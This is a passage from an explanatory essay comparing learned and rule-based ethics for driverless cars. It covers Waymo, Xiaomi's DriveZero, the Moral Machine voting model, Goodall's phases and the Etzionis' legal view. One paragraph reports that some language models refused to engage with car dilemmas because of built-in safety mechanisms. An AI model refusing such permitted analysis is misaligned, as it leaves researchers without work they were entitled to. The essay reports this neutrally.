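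Their policy learned from a combined objective:

expected total reward + λ × (how probable the policy makes the human's actions).

The number λ sets how much imitation counts relative to the reward. The reward was zero as long as the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and a metre inside the edge of the road. Past either limit, it fell by one for each metre, so a gap of 40 centimetres to another car scored −0.6. The off-road part of the reward could go no lower than −2. The researchers left everything else to imitation, including when to give way and how quickly to pull away.

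They compared this policy with behavioural cloning, with a closed-loop form of imitation that lets the learner experience the results of its actions, and with reinforcement learning alone. A policy failed a segment if it hit something or left the road. These are the results after training on the hardest 10% of segments:

| Training method | Failures on hardest 1% | Failures on all segments | Distance covered, relative to human |
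|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Combining imitation with a reward led to 38% fewer failures on the hardest segments than closed-loop imitation alone. Across all segments, however, closed-loop imitation did slightly better and covered more ground. The reward helped most where examples of human driving were scarce. A car trained on the reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and made poor progress.

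Lu and colleagues also sorted a sample of 80 failures by cause, 40 from the combined policy and 40 from closed-loop imitation. The combined policy left the road less often, but seven of its collisions came from drifting into another lane or merging badly, compared with none for closed-loop imitation. The combined policy's reward did not cover lanes or traffic rules. Another 15 of its failures were partly caused by the simulator, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and hit the policy's car when it was no longer where the human driver had been.

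### Systems in 2025 and 2026

Waymo has since put this kind of training into a much larger system. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai describes a few large models that turn sensor data into driving decisions. Waymo trains and tests them in closed-loop simulation, where simulated traffic reacts to the car. For example, if the car brakes for someone cutting across three lanes, the vehicles behind it respond. Thirumalai calls this kind of simulation essential for reinforcement learning.

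Waymo tunes a separate AI system, the Critic, to detect dangerous or illegal manoeuvres, uncomfortable braking and jerky turns, both on the road and in simulation. Another system on board the car checks every path the driving models propose against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes this check as independent of the driving models, though it too uses AI. Pomerleau used roughly the same arrangement when he gave his obstacle network priority over his road-following network, but Waymo's constraints also include the law.

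This is Waymo's account of its own product, and it gives no figures for how often the onboard check rejects a path or how often the check is wrong. It is good evidence of what the company considers necessary, but weak evidence of how well each part works.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, first released in 2025, produce a written explanation of the situation along with a path. NVIDIA trains them on human driving first and then uses reinforcement learning, partly to make the path agree with the explanation. In 2018, the London company Wayve taught a car to keep its lane by rewarding it for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. Tesla said in 2024 that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its city-driving software. Tesla selects clips of drivers it considers good, but it has published too little about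 its training for outsiders to tell how much of the network's driving comes from copying those drivers and how much from objectives its engineers added.

Xiaomi's car division has gone furthest in removing human driving from the training targets and has published the most detail. In *DriveZero* (2026), a team led by Hao He and three colleagues describes a two-stage system. In the first stage, a "teacher" learns entirely by reinforcement learning, starting from random weights. The simulator gives it the exact positions of the road and everything on it, so it does not use cameras. The team ran almost 200,000 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors, and training took about 21 hours. In the second stage, a "student" that has only camera images learns to imitate the teacher's paths instead of a human driver's.

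On NAVSIM, a public benchmark that scores short planned paths on recorded scenes, the best version of the student scored 95.3 and the human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8. The humans scored 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, while the student scored 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. The student scored higher on progress, with 92.5 against the humans' 87.5. The team shows scenes in which the human hesitated or stayed still on a clear road while the student drove on. The student was at a disadvantage in one respect, because the other cars in a recording had already reacted to the human and could not react to the student. But the claim of "surpassing the human driver" rests on the student's greater progress, which outweighed its slightly lower safety scores in the benchmark's formula.

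The part of the student that chooses between 64 candidate paths also learned to predict the six components of the benchmark's score, which helped it on the test. The team also tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator where the car's own actions determine what its cameras see. Without special training for HUGSIM, the student completed 54.5% of its routes on average. That was the best result the team reported, but the student is still far from ready to carry passengers. Xiaomi has driven a small number of real cars with the teacher and published a video. The team ran all of these tests itself, although other researchers can compare their systems on the same public benchmarks.

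*DriveZero* also still uses recordings of human driving, which supply the scenes, the movements of pedestrians, and the destinations the teacher learns to reach. When the student learned only from the teacher's paths for the recorded routes, it scored 93.61, slightly below the 93.92 it reached with human paths. It beat the human-trained version, scoring 94.41, only when it also learned from the teacher's paths to other destinations from the same starting points. The recordings could not supply those paths because each one shows only the route the driver took.

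### What engineers now have to decide

The Xiaomi team's reward for each step, leaving aside a one-off bonus of 0.5 for reaching a destination, is

penalty for a serious event + (1/110) × (product of six scores between 0 and 1).

The six scores cover crossing lanes, following the centre line, keeping clear of the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the team multiplies them, a perfect score for comfort cannot make up for a zero for speeding. A training run lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, and faultless driving earns at most 1 from these scores. The penalty for a collision is 1. The penalty for leaving the road starts at 2 and increases with the car's speed. Either event ends the run.

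These numbers amount to a ranking of outcomes. At the base values, the penalty for leaving the road is twice the penalty for a collision, and the listed collision penalty is the same whether the car hits a van or a pedestrian. The team probably chose the numbers because they trained a good driver, not to rank harms by how bad they are. But a policy that maximises the score will still act on the ranking, including when some harm is unavoidable.

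The main version of the reward has no penalty for running a red light. In a separate, smaller experiment, the team added one, and the teacher's rate of running lights that the human had obeyed fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. Its scores on the driving benchmark nuPlan also fell in all six test settings, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because nuPlan does not count red lights, which gives a team that cares only about its ranking a reason to leave the penalty out.

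These findings weaken the precedent that Etzioni and Etzioni granted to supporters of bottom-up ethics. In 2017 they accepted that cars had learned the non-ethical part of driving from people, and disputed only whether ethics could be learned the same way. Waymo's researchers have since found that copying people was not enough even to get a car past a parked one, and they fixed the problem by writing a penalty for collisions into the code. Someone who wants cars to learn ethics as they learned to drive would now have to explain who writes the penalties for unethical driving.

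Written principles may not be enough on their own. Lu and colleagues got jerky, hesitant driving when they used a reward without imitation. The Xiaomi team did without human paths, but needed a longer list of objectives, along with recorded scenes and destinations. Drivers know a good deal about sharing a road that engineers have found hard to write down. The engineers also had an easy case, because nobody disputes that a car should avoid hitting things. People are more likely to disagree about how large a gap to keep. Waymo's 2022 reward used a one-metre margin by default, and the researchers judged that setting by how many simulated cars crashed or left the road.

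## The case for learning ethical choices from people

Engineers could use preference learning, rather than their own judgement alone, to set any penalties and safety margins a car needs that recordings of human driving don't show. This means fitting a model to people's judgements of many driving situations. Supporters think a car could learn ethics this way even though no one has managed to write the ethics down.

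The argument begins with how people acquire morals. Most adults have never studied moral theory. They learned right from wrong as children, from examples, praise and correction, and most can recognise a selfish driver at once. In PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?*, Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the 2016 survey on sacrificing passengers, calls machines "kind of like children" and says they need good teaching from the right people. The comparison is loose, because a child can ask why and usually minds upsetting others. But the argument only requires that examples can convey moral knowledge nobody has put into words, and children's upbringing is good evidence that examples can do this.

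Written principles don't cover every situation a car may face. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) rewrote Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics for cars to show how badly they would work. A car that applied the rule against harming people literally could not brake hard to avoid a crash, because its passengers might get whiplash. It might not even leave the driveway, since entering traffic puts somebody at risk. Programmers could add exceptions, but freak accidents and new road layouts would keep producing cases they had not thought of.

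A single instruction to minimise damage has a different problem. If the car measured damage in money, it would steer into the cheaper of two vehicles. If it tried to minimise injuries, it would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, or a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. Most people feel it is wrong to penalise the motorcyclist for wearing a helmet, but few would have thought to write a rule about it beforehand.

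Goodall compares ethics with translation. For years, experts tried to write down the rules of language for computers, but programs that learned from examples then did much better. Cars already rely on such learning. No engineer could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, yet detectors learn to tell a person from a postbox. It is less certain that moral judgements are regular enough to learn, because people agree about them less than about translations or pedestrians.

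Etzioni and Etzioni warn about copying what drivers commonly do. Supporters can also answer this warning by asking people to judge driving rather than demonstrate it.

### Goodall's three phases

Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, wanted cars to learn ethics only within limits. He described a crash that even a car with perfect sensors could not avoid. The car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus returns to its own lane and otherwise ends in a severe collision.

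He suggests a simple formula for comparing these paths:

f(X) = sum of s(x) × P(x | X) over all possible outcomes x,

where X is the path, P(x | X) is the probability that it leads to outcome x, and s(x) is how bad that outcome would be. Suppose that driving off the bridge has a severity of 90, the head-on crash 50 and a failed squeeze 80. If the bus has a 10% chance of correcting itself, squeezing past scores 0.9 × 80 = 72, and the car should hit the bus head-on. If the chance is 40%, squeezing past scores 48 and becomes the best option. The car can estimate the probabilities from sensor data and physics. The severities, which are invented here, have to weigh deaths, injuries and property against one another, and Goodall considers them the most morally difficult part of the calculation.

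In phase 1 of his plan, the car relies on written rules that carmakers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on openly. For example, they might agree that injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users come first. If the rules conflict or do not cover a case, the car brakes and tries to avoid a collision.

Phase 2 adds a neural network for the cases that the rules leave open. Engineers would train it on simulated crashes and on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. People would score the possible actions and their results as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. The phase 1 rules would still limit what the network could choose. Goodall said in 2014 that the software for this did not yet exist. He also warned that the training cases must be varied, because a network trained on only a narrow set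 could learn morals nobody intended.

Phase 2 uses recordings of real crashes, but the network learns from the scores people give them, not from what the drivers did. Goodall wanted this because a driver may push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and a network that copied him would learn how people behave instead of what they believe is right.

Goodall's main worry was that engineers could reproduce a neural network's decision after a crash, using the same data, without learning why the car acted as it did or how to fix it. Because customers want a car that protects them, a manufacturer could also exploit this by biasing the network towards the car's own passengers. The bias could go unnoticed in the weights until someone analysed long-term crash trends. Goodall therefore advised against relying on learned ethics without human-written rules.

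Phase 3 would require the car to explain its decisions in ordinary language. Researchers already had methods for extracting approximate rules from a trained network, though Goodall noted that these rules don't represent every decision accurately and can be too complicated to help. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models now write an explanation along with each path, which is closer to what he proposed. But a fluent explanation can still leave out what determined the path.

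Rahwan thinks it makes more sense to look at how a machine behaves than at how its algorithm works. When people hire a driver, he told PBS, they "don't open their brains" to check that the driver is ethical. Judging by behavior is reasonable for everyday driving, where a car soon builds up a record. But cases where harm is unavoidable are so rare that a car could have a serious bias for its whole working life without it ever showing.

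### A value measured from real driving

People's conduct on the road can also reveal something like a value, at least where the stakes are small. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how much weight a person gives to someone else's reward compared with their own. They express it as an angle, φ. When two drivers meet, the first driver's utility is

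g₁ = cos(φ₁) × r₁ + sin(φ₁) × r₂,

where r₁ is that driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's. The rewards can reflect delay, comfort, progress and distance from other cars. At 0° a driver is egoistic and counts only r₁. At 45° both rewards count equally, which the team calls prosocial. At 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only r₂. A competitive driver, at about −45°, benefits from the other driver's loss.

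Suppose that a driver who lets another car merge loses 1 unit of reward and the other driver gains 2, while both get zero if he closes the gap. An egoistic driver's utility for giving way is −1, so he closes the gap. A driver at 45° has a utility of 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 2 = 0.71, so he gives way. The break-even point is about 27°. Anyone who sees a driver give way can infer that his angle is above 27°, provided the assumed rewards are right. If he actually lost only 0.2 from the delay, any angle above about 6° would explain why he gave way.

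Schwarting and colleagues did this with whole paths instead of single choices. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward functions from recorded human driving, and treated each encounter as a game in which every driver does the best they can given what the others do. They calculated the path a driver would take at each of several candidate angles and picked the angle whose path came closest to the real one. A car could repeat this while driving to update its estimate as the other vehicle moves.

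The researchers tested the method on 92 merges from NGSIM, a collection of traffic recordings that includes US Highway 101. They compared its average squared error in predicted positions with that of a simpler model that did not treat driving as a game. If the simpler model's error is set at 1, the error was 0.947 for a game in which every driver was egoistic, 0.821 with the best fixed angle, and 0.753 with an angle re-estimated during the encounter. The 25% improvement they highlight compares the last figure with the simpler model. A comparison with the egoistic game is a fairer test of what the angle adds, and it gives an improvement of about 20%.

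This method does learn from conduct, and it shows that ordinary driving contains measurable information about how people treat one another. It is less clear that the angle measures a driver's values. An angle that changed during the encounter predicted better than a fixed one, so it may partly reflect the driver's circumstances. The team also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, which could be due as much to running out of road as to character. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds that drivers tend to do what the drivers around them are doing. Because a merge usually involves only a short delay, a driver's behavior there is weak evidence of how that driver would weigh injuries.

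Knowing other drivers' angles also doesn't determine what the car's own angle should be. Schwarting and colleagues mention that a user could set it, that the car could become more competitive during a merge, and that designers might want a prosocial car. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses the same formula for a car meeting a pedestrian. The designers chose to consider only angles between 0° and 90°, rather than learning the range from anyone's driving, because they wanted the car to yield where necessary.

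Drivers in real traffic almost never choose whom to hit. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019) describes a program for recording such choices in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The player steers a car that accelerates by itself and can only swerve left or right. Potential victims stand on each side of the road, and invisible barriers can ensure that the car hits someone or something. The program records the result of each collision and details of the pedestrians, such as age, gender and whether they are pregnant or disabled.

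The developers hoped to use inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's values from these records and then train cars on those values, but in 2019 this was still a plan. The data would capture a kind of behavior, although players know that nobody will get hurt. The accelerating car also creates the time pressure that Goodall wanted to avoid.

### A vote among models of voters

Asking people for their judgement can produce far more data. The Moral Machine, a website Rahwan helped to create, shows visitors 13 dilemmas at a time. In each one, a car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses which of two groups should die. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that learns entirely from stated judgement and could make such decisions in a car. The researchers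 intended it only for cases where no technical solution exists and the law does not provide an answer.

People first compare pairs of options. The system represents each option as a list of numbers describing the group that would die. The numbers encode whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, including pregnant women, female doctors and dogs.

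The system then builds a separate model of each voter. It assumes that a voter gives option x an average utility of β · x, which means multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Some random variation is added to this utility, so a voter who usually prefers one option will sometimes choose the other. The probability of choosing x over z is

Φ(β · x − β · z),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. The system looks for the weights β that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

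Next, it averages the weights of all the voters, counting everyone equally. A car has only a split second before a crash, too little time to run 1.3 million models. At runtime, the car uses the averaged weights to calculate the utility of each available option and chooses the option with the highest utility.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this option is a winner in the averaged model under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never counts extra support against an option. Designers would therefore not have to argue about which of these rules to use.

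For example, suppose a car can stay in its lane and kill two pedestrians, or swerve and kill its one passenger. Three voters have these invented weights:

| Voter | Weight per pedestrian killed | Weight per passenger killed | Utility of staying | Utility of swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Ben | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Cara | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
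| Average | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Swerving has the higher average utility, so the car swerves, as Ana and Cara would want. But the average also depends on how strongly each voter feels. If Ben's weight for a passenger were −3.4, the average would be about −1.67. The car would then stay in its lane and kill the two pedestrians, although two of the three voters would still prefer it to swerve. A vote among the three separate models would result in swerving.

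The team tested how well the system learns voters' weights and how often averaging changes the result in this way. They began with artificial voters whose true weights they knew, using ten features and five options per case. The learned models chose the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons from each voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. In a separate test, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in up to 93.9% of cases. On the Moral Machine data, it agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

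These last figures measure the averaged model's agreement with the models of individual voters, not agreement with real people. The models may well be inaccurate, because the average visitor made only about 14 comparisons and each model has 23 weights. In tests on artificial voters with 20 features, the learned models chose the right winner only 74.6% of the time, even after 30 comparisons per voter. The team argues that much of the noise from careless or inconsistent answers cancels out across so many voters. This is plausible for random errors, but averaging cannot remove a bias that most visitors share.

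The method can do better with careful, well-informed voters. Some of the same researchers helped build a similar system for a Pittsburgh food charity, which had to decide where to send donations. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

Voting also does not settle which features the car should consider. The Moral Machine includes gender and profession, which many people think should not affect who lives. It leaves out probabilities and degrees of injury, which a real car would have to account for. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only when those principles give no answer, much as Goodall's network would fill the gaps in his rules.

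Researchers can also collect judgements about less extreme situations. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of people in Germany how driverless cars should manoeuvre in everyday traffic. Respondents wanted the cars to do more than avoid collisions, and were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Answers like these could help set the gaps and margins a car needs on every trip.

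### The Ethical Decision Head

Developers of chatbots often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and a policy then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to unavoidable crashes. Their program would take over from a car's ordinary software only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and would then choose whether to keep course, swerve left or swerve right.

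The team created 200 crash scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. They described each scenario with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each direction. A written codebook gave the utilitarian answer for each scenario, which was the action that causes the fewest casualties. That answer was to swerve left in 100 scenarios, keep course in 60 and swerve right in 40. In a separate exercise, raters with no training in the relevant moral theories compared pairs of possible paths and chose the more ethically appropriate one.

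The reward model gives each path a score R. It predicts that a rater will prefer path A to path B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The policy then trained for two million steps. Its reward weighted the reward model's score at 0.7 and fixed safety terms at 0.3.

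After this training, the policy gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A policy that always swerved left would be right in half of the full set. When the team removed the human feedback and trained the policy directly on a reward they had designed, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the 90.3% comes from a training curve. It cannot be a single score on the 40 test scenarios, since each scenario counts for 2.5 percentage points.

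In about half the scenarios, the policy sacrificed the car's own occupants instead of giving the utilitarian answer. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to the raters, who had favoured self-sacrifice. They conclude that the policy learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

The evidence for this is thin. There were only two raters, both from a college population, and the team accepts that the findings describe these two people's preferences. The policy swerved right in some of the 200 scenarios but never left. Neither admiration for self-sacrifice nor a dislike of causing harm by acting would explain that difference by itself. The team also reports that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings, so a training failure probably explains some of the low score.

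The 42.5% also measures agreement with the codebook, so a policy that had learned the raters' views perfectly would still score badly if the raters disagreed with the codebook. To find out whether the policy had learned from the raters, the team would need to compare its choices with ratings that were not used in training. The experiment shows how developers could turn stated judgements into driving decisions, but it provides very little evidence about what people value.

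### Language models as a source of judgement

Some researchers have studied large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a possible source of moral judgement for cars. These models learn from huge amounts of text, including what people have written about right and wrong. They therefore learn about ethics mostly from the judgements people state, many of which are not about driving.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come closer to the choices of the Moral Machine's visitors. The improvement follows a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor reduces its distance from human choices by a roughly constant proportion. The pattern holds after accounting for model family and reasoning ability. This suggests that models trained on general text pick up moral preferences without anyone listing them, which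 is somewhat encouraging for supporters of learned ethics. But it also means that larger models are more likely to reproduce whatever is wrong with the survey answers.

Language models' moral judgements can also be unstable. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) asked models to answer as people with different backgrounds. The answers changed substantially, and a persona's politics made the most difference. The models it tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are several generations old. If current models behave the same way, a few words in a car's instructions could change whom it protects.

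*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared models from several companies on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Asking the models to reason explicitly often made them more decisive but also made them disagree more with one another. A developer would then have to decide which model's judgement to trust, and asking for more reasoning would not settle the matter.

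*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that some models often refused to engage with car dilemmas because of their built-in safety mechanisms. The project trained models further towards either "rational" or "moral" preferences and then tested them on these dilemmas. Such training can make a model's answers more predictable, but the developers must first choose which preferences it should have.

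Language models can at least give reasons, as Goodall wanted in phase 3. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorts the reasons they give for their choices in car dilemmas into 16 types, some based on outcomes and others on duties. An engineer could use a classification like this to check whether a model's reasons are consistent across cases, but not whether those reasons produced its choices.

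All five of these projects tested models on written dilemmas. A model could choose well between two described crashes and still be unable to recognise a crash from camera images or decide in time to act. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is closer to actual driving. It proposes that a language model make a car's decisions, looking up guidance from Chinese philosophy as needed. The model has learned from what people wrote, but its designers choose which tradition guides it, so the proposal is partly top-down.

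## The case for taking ethics from law and stated principles

When designers choose a philosophical tradition for a language model to consult, they make a moral decision before the car has learned anything. Critics of learned ethics think people should make such decisions and state them openly. Etzioni and Etzioni would leave most of these decisions to legislatures and courts. They begin by arguing that a car cannot learn ethics by watching drivers.

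### The argument against learning by observation

Their argument takes up about a page and has four steps.

1. Learning to respond to a traffic light differs from coming to appreciate why a driver must take special care around a cyclist. The cars that learned to steer are therefore no precedent for learning ethics.
2. Choices about whom to injure in an inevitable crash are very rare, and each differs from the last. A kitten causes one and a school bus the next, so a car would have to follow one driver for several lifetimes to learn from them.
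3. A car could learn from millions of drivers instead, but then it would learn what drivers commonly do, which may include speeding, tailgating and road rage.
4. People in a crash may react by reflex, in which case a recording of what they did doesn't show what they thought was right.

The claim about traffic lights is conceptual. It concerns what learning ethics means, so no count of miles or crashes could refute it. The claims about rarity and reflexes are empirical. The claim about crowds is partly empirical and partly conceptual. Researchers can measure how often drivers tailgate, but no measurement could show that a practice is right because it is common, even if every driver behaved ethically.

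The subject also changes between the argument's first and second steps. Drivers pass cyclists every day, usually with time to think, so rarity and reflexes don't prevent a car from learning care around cyclists. They are objections only to learning what to do when harm is unavoidable. Even there, Etzioni and Etzioni weaken their point later in the article by remarking that advanced learning systems regularly handle situations they have never seen. If so, a car doesn't need to see every kind of crash before it can handle one.

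### Acting rightly without knowing why

At a red light, a driver only has to stop, but care around a cyclist might mean hanging back, passing wide or not sounding the horn. The driver works out which from knowing how easily the cyclist could get hurt. A car may not know this in the way a person does.

A cyclist needs a driverless car to behave well, whatever it understands. Allen, Wallach and Smit set machine ethics this practical aim in 2006, and *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers, gives a reason for it. Kuipers regards morality as one way a society gets its members to be trustworthy, so that they can cooperate. A driverless car earns trust by obeying traffic laws, signalling its intentions, taking turns and giving way when it should, and other people can see whether it does these things. He concludes that robots can follow social norms without being true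 moral agents who take responsibility for their actions.

Etzioni and Etzioni would have trouble rejecting this reply. They deny that cars are moral agents, and they compare a car that has learned to speed to a malfunctioning tool, which people should reprogram instead of trying to improve its character. They accept a car that obeys the speed limit without understanding why there is one. It is hard to see why that wouldn't also be enough for a rule about how much room to leave a bicycle.

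Understanding may still matter because of its effect on behaviour in new situations. A driver who knows why cyclists need room will also leave room for a nervous horse, but a policy that has only linked the outline of a bicycle to a small turn of the wheel may not. ALVINN, which had learned to steer by a ditch on its right, swerved about when the ditch was on its left. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make a more general version of the point in *Taking Principles Seriously*. Anyone who can judge that Jane would be wrong to lie to Mary can also judge that Mary would be wrong to lie to Jane, and they doubt that a network relying only on associations can do this systematically. Language models now handle such swaps easily, though the doubt is still reasonable for a network trained only on driving data. Engineers can test this form of the objection by putting a horse in the simulator and seeing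 what the car does.

Kuipers thinks a car would generalise best from a large store of examples, because simple rules only approximate the boundary between right and wrong. He writes each example as ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩, where S is a situation, A is the action someone took, S′ is what resulted and v is a moral evaluation such as "good" or "bad". The car looks for stored situations that resemble its own, adapts the actions that turned out well and avoids those that turned out badly. Later, when there is time, it evaluates the result and stores that too. The car can condense many similar examples into a rule.

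Near misses, which are far more common than unavoidable crashes, would supply many of these examples. Suppose a ball bounces into the road from between parked cars and a child runs after it, but the car stops just in time. The system could look back for the moment when slowing down would have prevented the emergency, and learn to slow down for the ball. This partly addresses the worry about rarity, since a car that learns to avoid dilemmas has less need to know how to resolve them.

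Kuipers offers this as a sketch and lists many unsolved problems, including whether a car should store ethical examples separately from other driving skills. He also assumes that something can supply the evaluation, v. A recording of the ball, the braking and the child contains S, A and S′, but v has to come from another source.

### From "is" to "ought"

Philosophers call this missing step the is-ought gap. Descriptive statements describe how things are, while normative statements concern how people should act. Kim and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Singer's formulation, which holds that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. If most drivers leave cyclists 80 centimetres of space, it doesn't follow that cars ought to do the same, or that they ought not to.

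The gap affects surveys as well as recordings of driving. Kim and colleagues give "Many people find deception to be unethical" as an example of a descriptive statement. It reports what people think, and "lying is unethical" doesn't follow from it. Preference learning therefore faces the same logical problem as behavioural cloning, although it avoids copying drivers' lapses. Etzioni and Etzioni accept in a footnote that descriptive and normative statements overlap in practice, but they still see a large difference between showing that the death penalty fails to deter killers and holding that the state should never deliberately take a life.

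One way to close the gap is to add a premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues concede that this makes the argument valid, but they ask what could justify having machines imitate people perfectly. They cite the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to learn conversation from Twitter users and learned racist and misogynistic remarks from some of them. Engineers would need a standard for identifying bad examples before they could remove them. Asking experts to identify them wouldn't solve the problem, because studies have found that professional ethicists' judgements of particular cases are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as other people's. Kim and colleagues conclude that the standard has to come from principles justified independently of the data.

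Supporters of law and stated principles are right that data alone cannot supply the standard, but learned ethics does not have to rely on data alone. Every argument for how a car should act needs a normative premise. Even an argument from law needs the premise that cars ought to obey the law. Supporters of learned ethics might start from the premise that a car should do what well-informed people largely agree it should do after thinking the case over. This is much easier to defend than requiring cars to imitate people perfectly, because it treats people's judgement as fallible evidence of what is right.

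Engineers already treat labels on photographs as evidence. An annotator's label doesn't make a shape a pedestrian, but it is good evidence that the shape is one. Moral judgements are harder to check, since nobody can go to the scene and observe whether a manoeuvre was wrong. Because of the is-ought gap, supporters of learning ethics from human judgements therefore have to explain why the judgements they collect are worth following, but the gap doesn't show that they can't.

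### A method with separate jobs for principles and data

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid that takes norms from principles and facts from observation. They start with an action plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". An ethical principle then implies a test proposition, a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Observation, including machine learning, helps determine whether that statement is true. For a driverless car, the plan being tested is the software designer's.

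One of their three principles, the generalisation principle, descends from Kant. Let C(a) stand for agent a's reasons and A(a) for the action, and let C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a) mean that a takes those reasons to justify that action. The plan passes if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ),

where P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to believe that everyone could adopt the same plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent still acted on them.

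In one example, a designer plans for an ambulance to use its siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. The test proposition is that the siren would still save time if every ambulance used it on every trip, emergency or not. Researchers could ask drivers how they would react. If most would start to ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A plan that used the siren only in emergencies would presumably pass. Researchers would be asking drivers about their behaviour, which the principle makes relevant, rather than whether the plan is right.

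Their utilitarian principle requires an agent to choose an action that it can rationally believe produces at least as much total benefit as any other ethical option. They apply it to a car joining a main road from a side street. In some places, drivers on the main road expect others to push in and make allowances for it. In others, nobody expects it, and pushing in could cause a crash. The same principle can therefore permit the manoeuvre in one city and forbid it in another. Designers can learn what local drivers expect from recordings of their driving, even if nobody would want a car to copy those drivers.

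The third principle, respect for autonomy, forbids a plan that the agent must believe is incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. In one example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. If the first car fails to brake, its designer cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will escape serious injury, an injury that would interfere with nearly anything the pedestrian had planned. If it brakes hard, the driver behind might still stop in time, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the car should brake.

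Most people would agree, but the reasoning is odd. Braking passes the test because a rear-end collision is avoidable, "even if this is improbable". A 1% chance that the driver behind escapes unhurt appears to count the same as a 99% chance. Goodall's formula, which multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability, would give very different results for the two. And if injury were certain either way, as in the tunnel example, both plans would seem to fail, leaving the car with no ethical option. The method is least helpful when harm is unavoidable, and those are the cases people raise most often.

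Kim and colleagues refer readers to the philosophical literature for a defence of their principles. A designer who prefers different principles could use the same procedure and reach different answers. Kim and colleagues also say that the part of the system that makes ethical decisions must consist of rules, citing a 2018 report that many companies were turning to rule-based AI. Leading developers have since moved towards trained models, but a team could still use the tests outside the car to vet the rules in a safety check like Waymo's.

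### Law, an ethics bot and chance

Etzioni and Etzioni want a simpler approach than this, because they think legislatures have already made many of the decisions that philosophers want cars to deliberate about. Society doesn't let each driver decide whether speeding, tailgating or running a red light is acceptable, so a driverless car shouldn't decide either. It should obey the law or be taken off the road, and its makers, programmers and owners should be liable for any harm it does.

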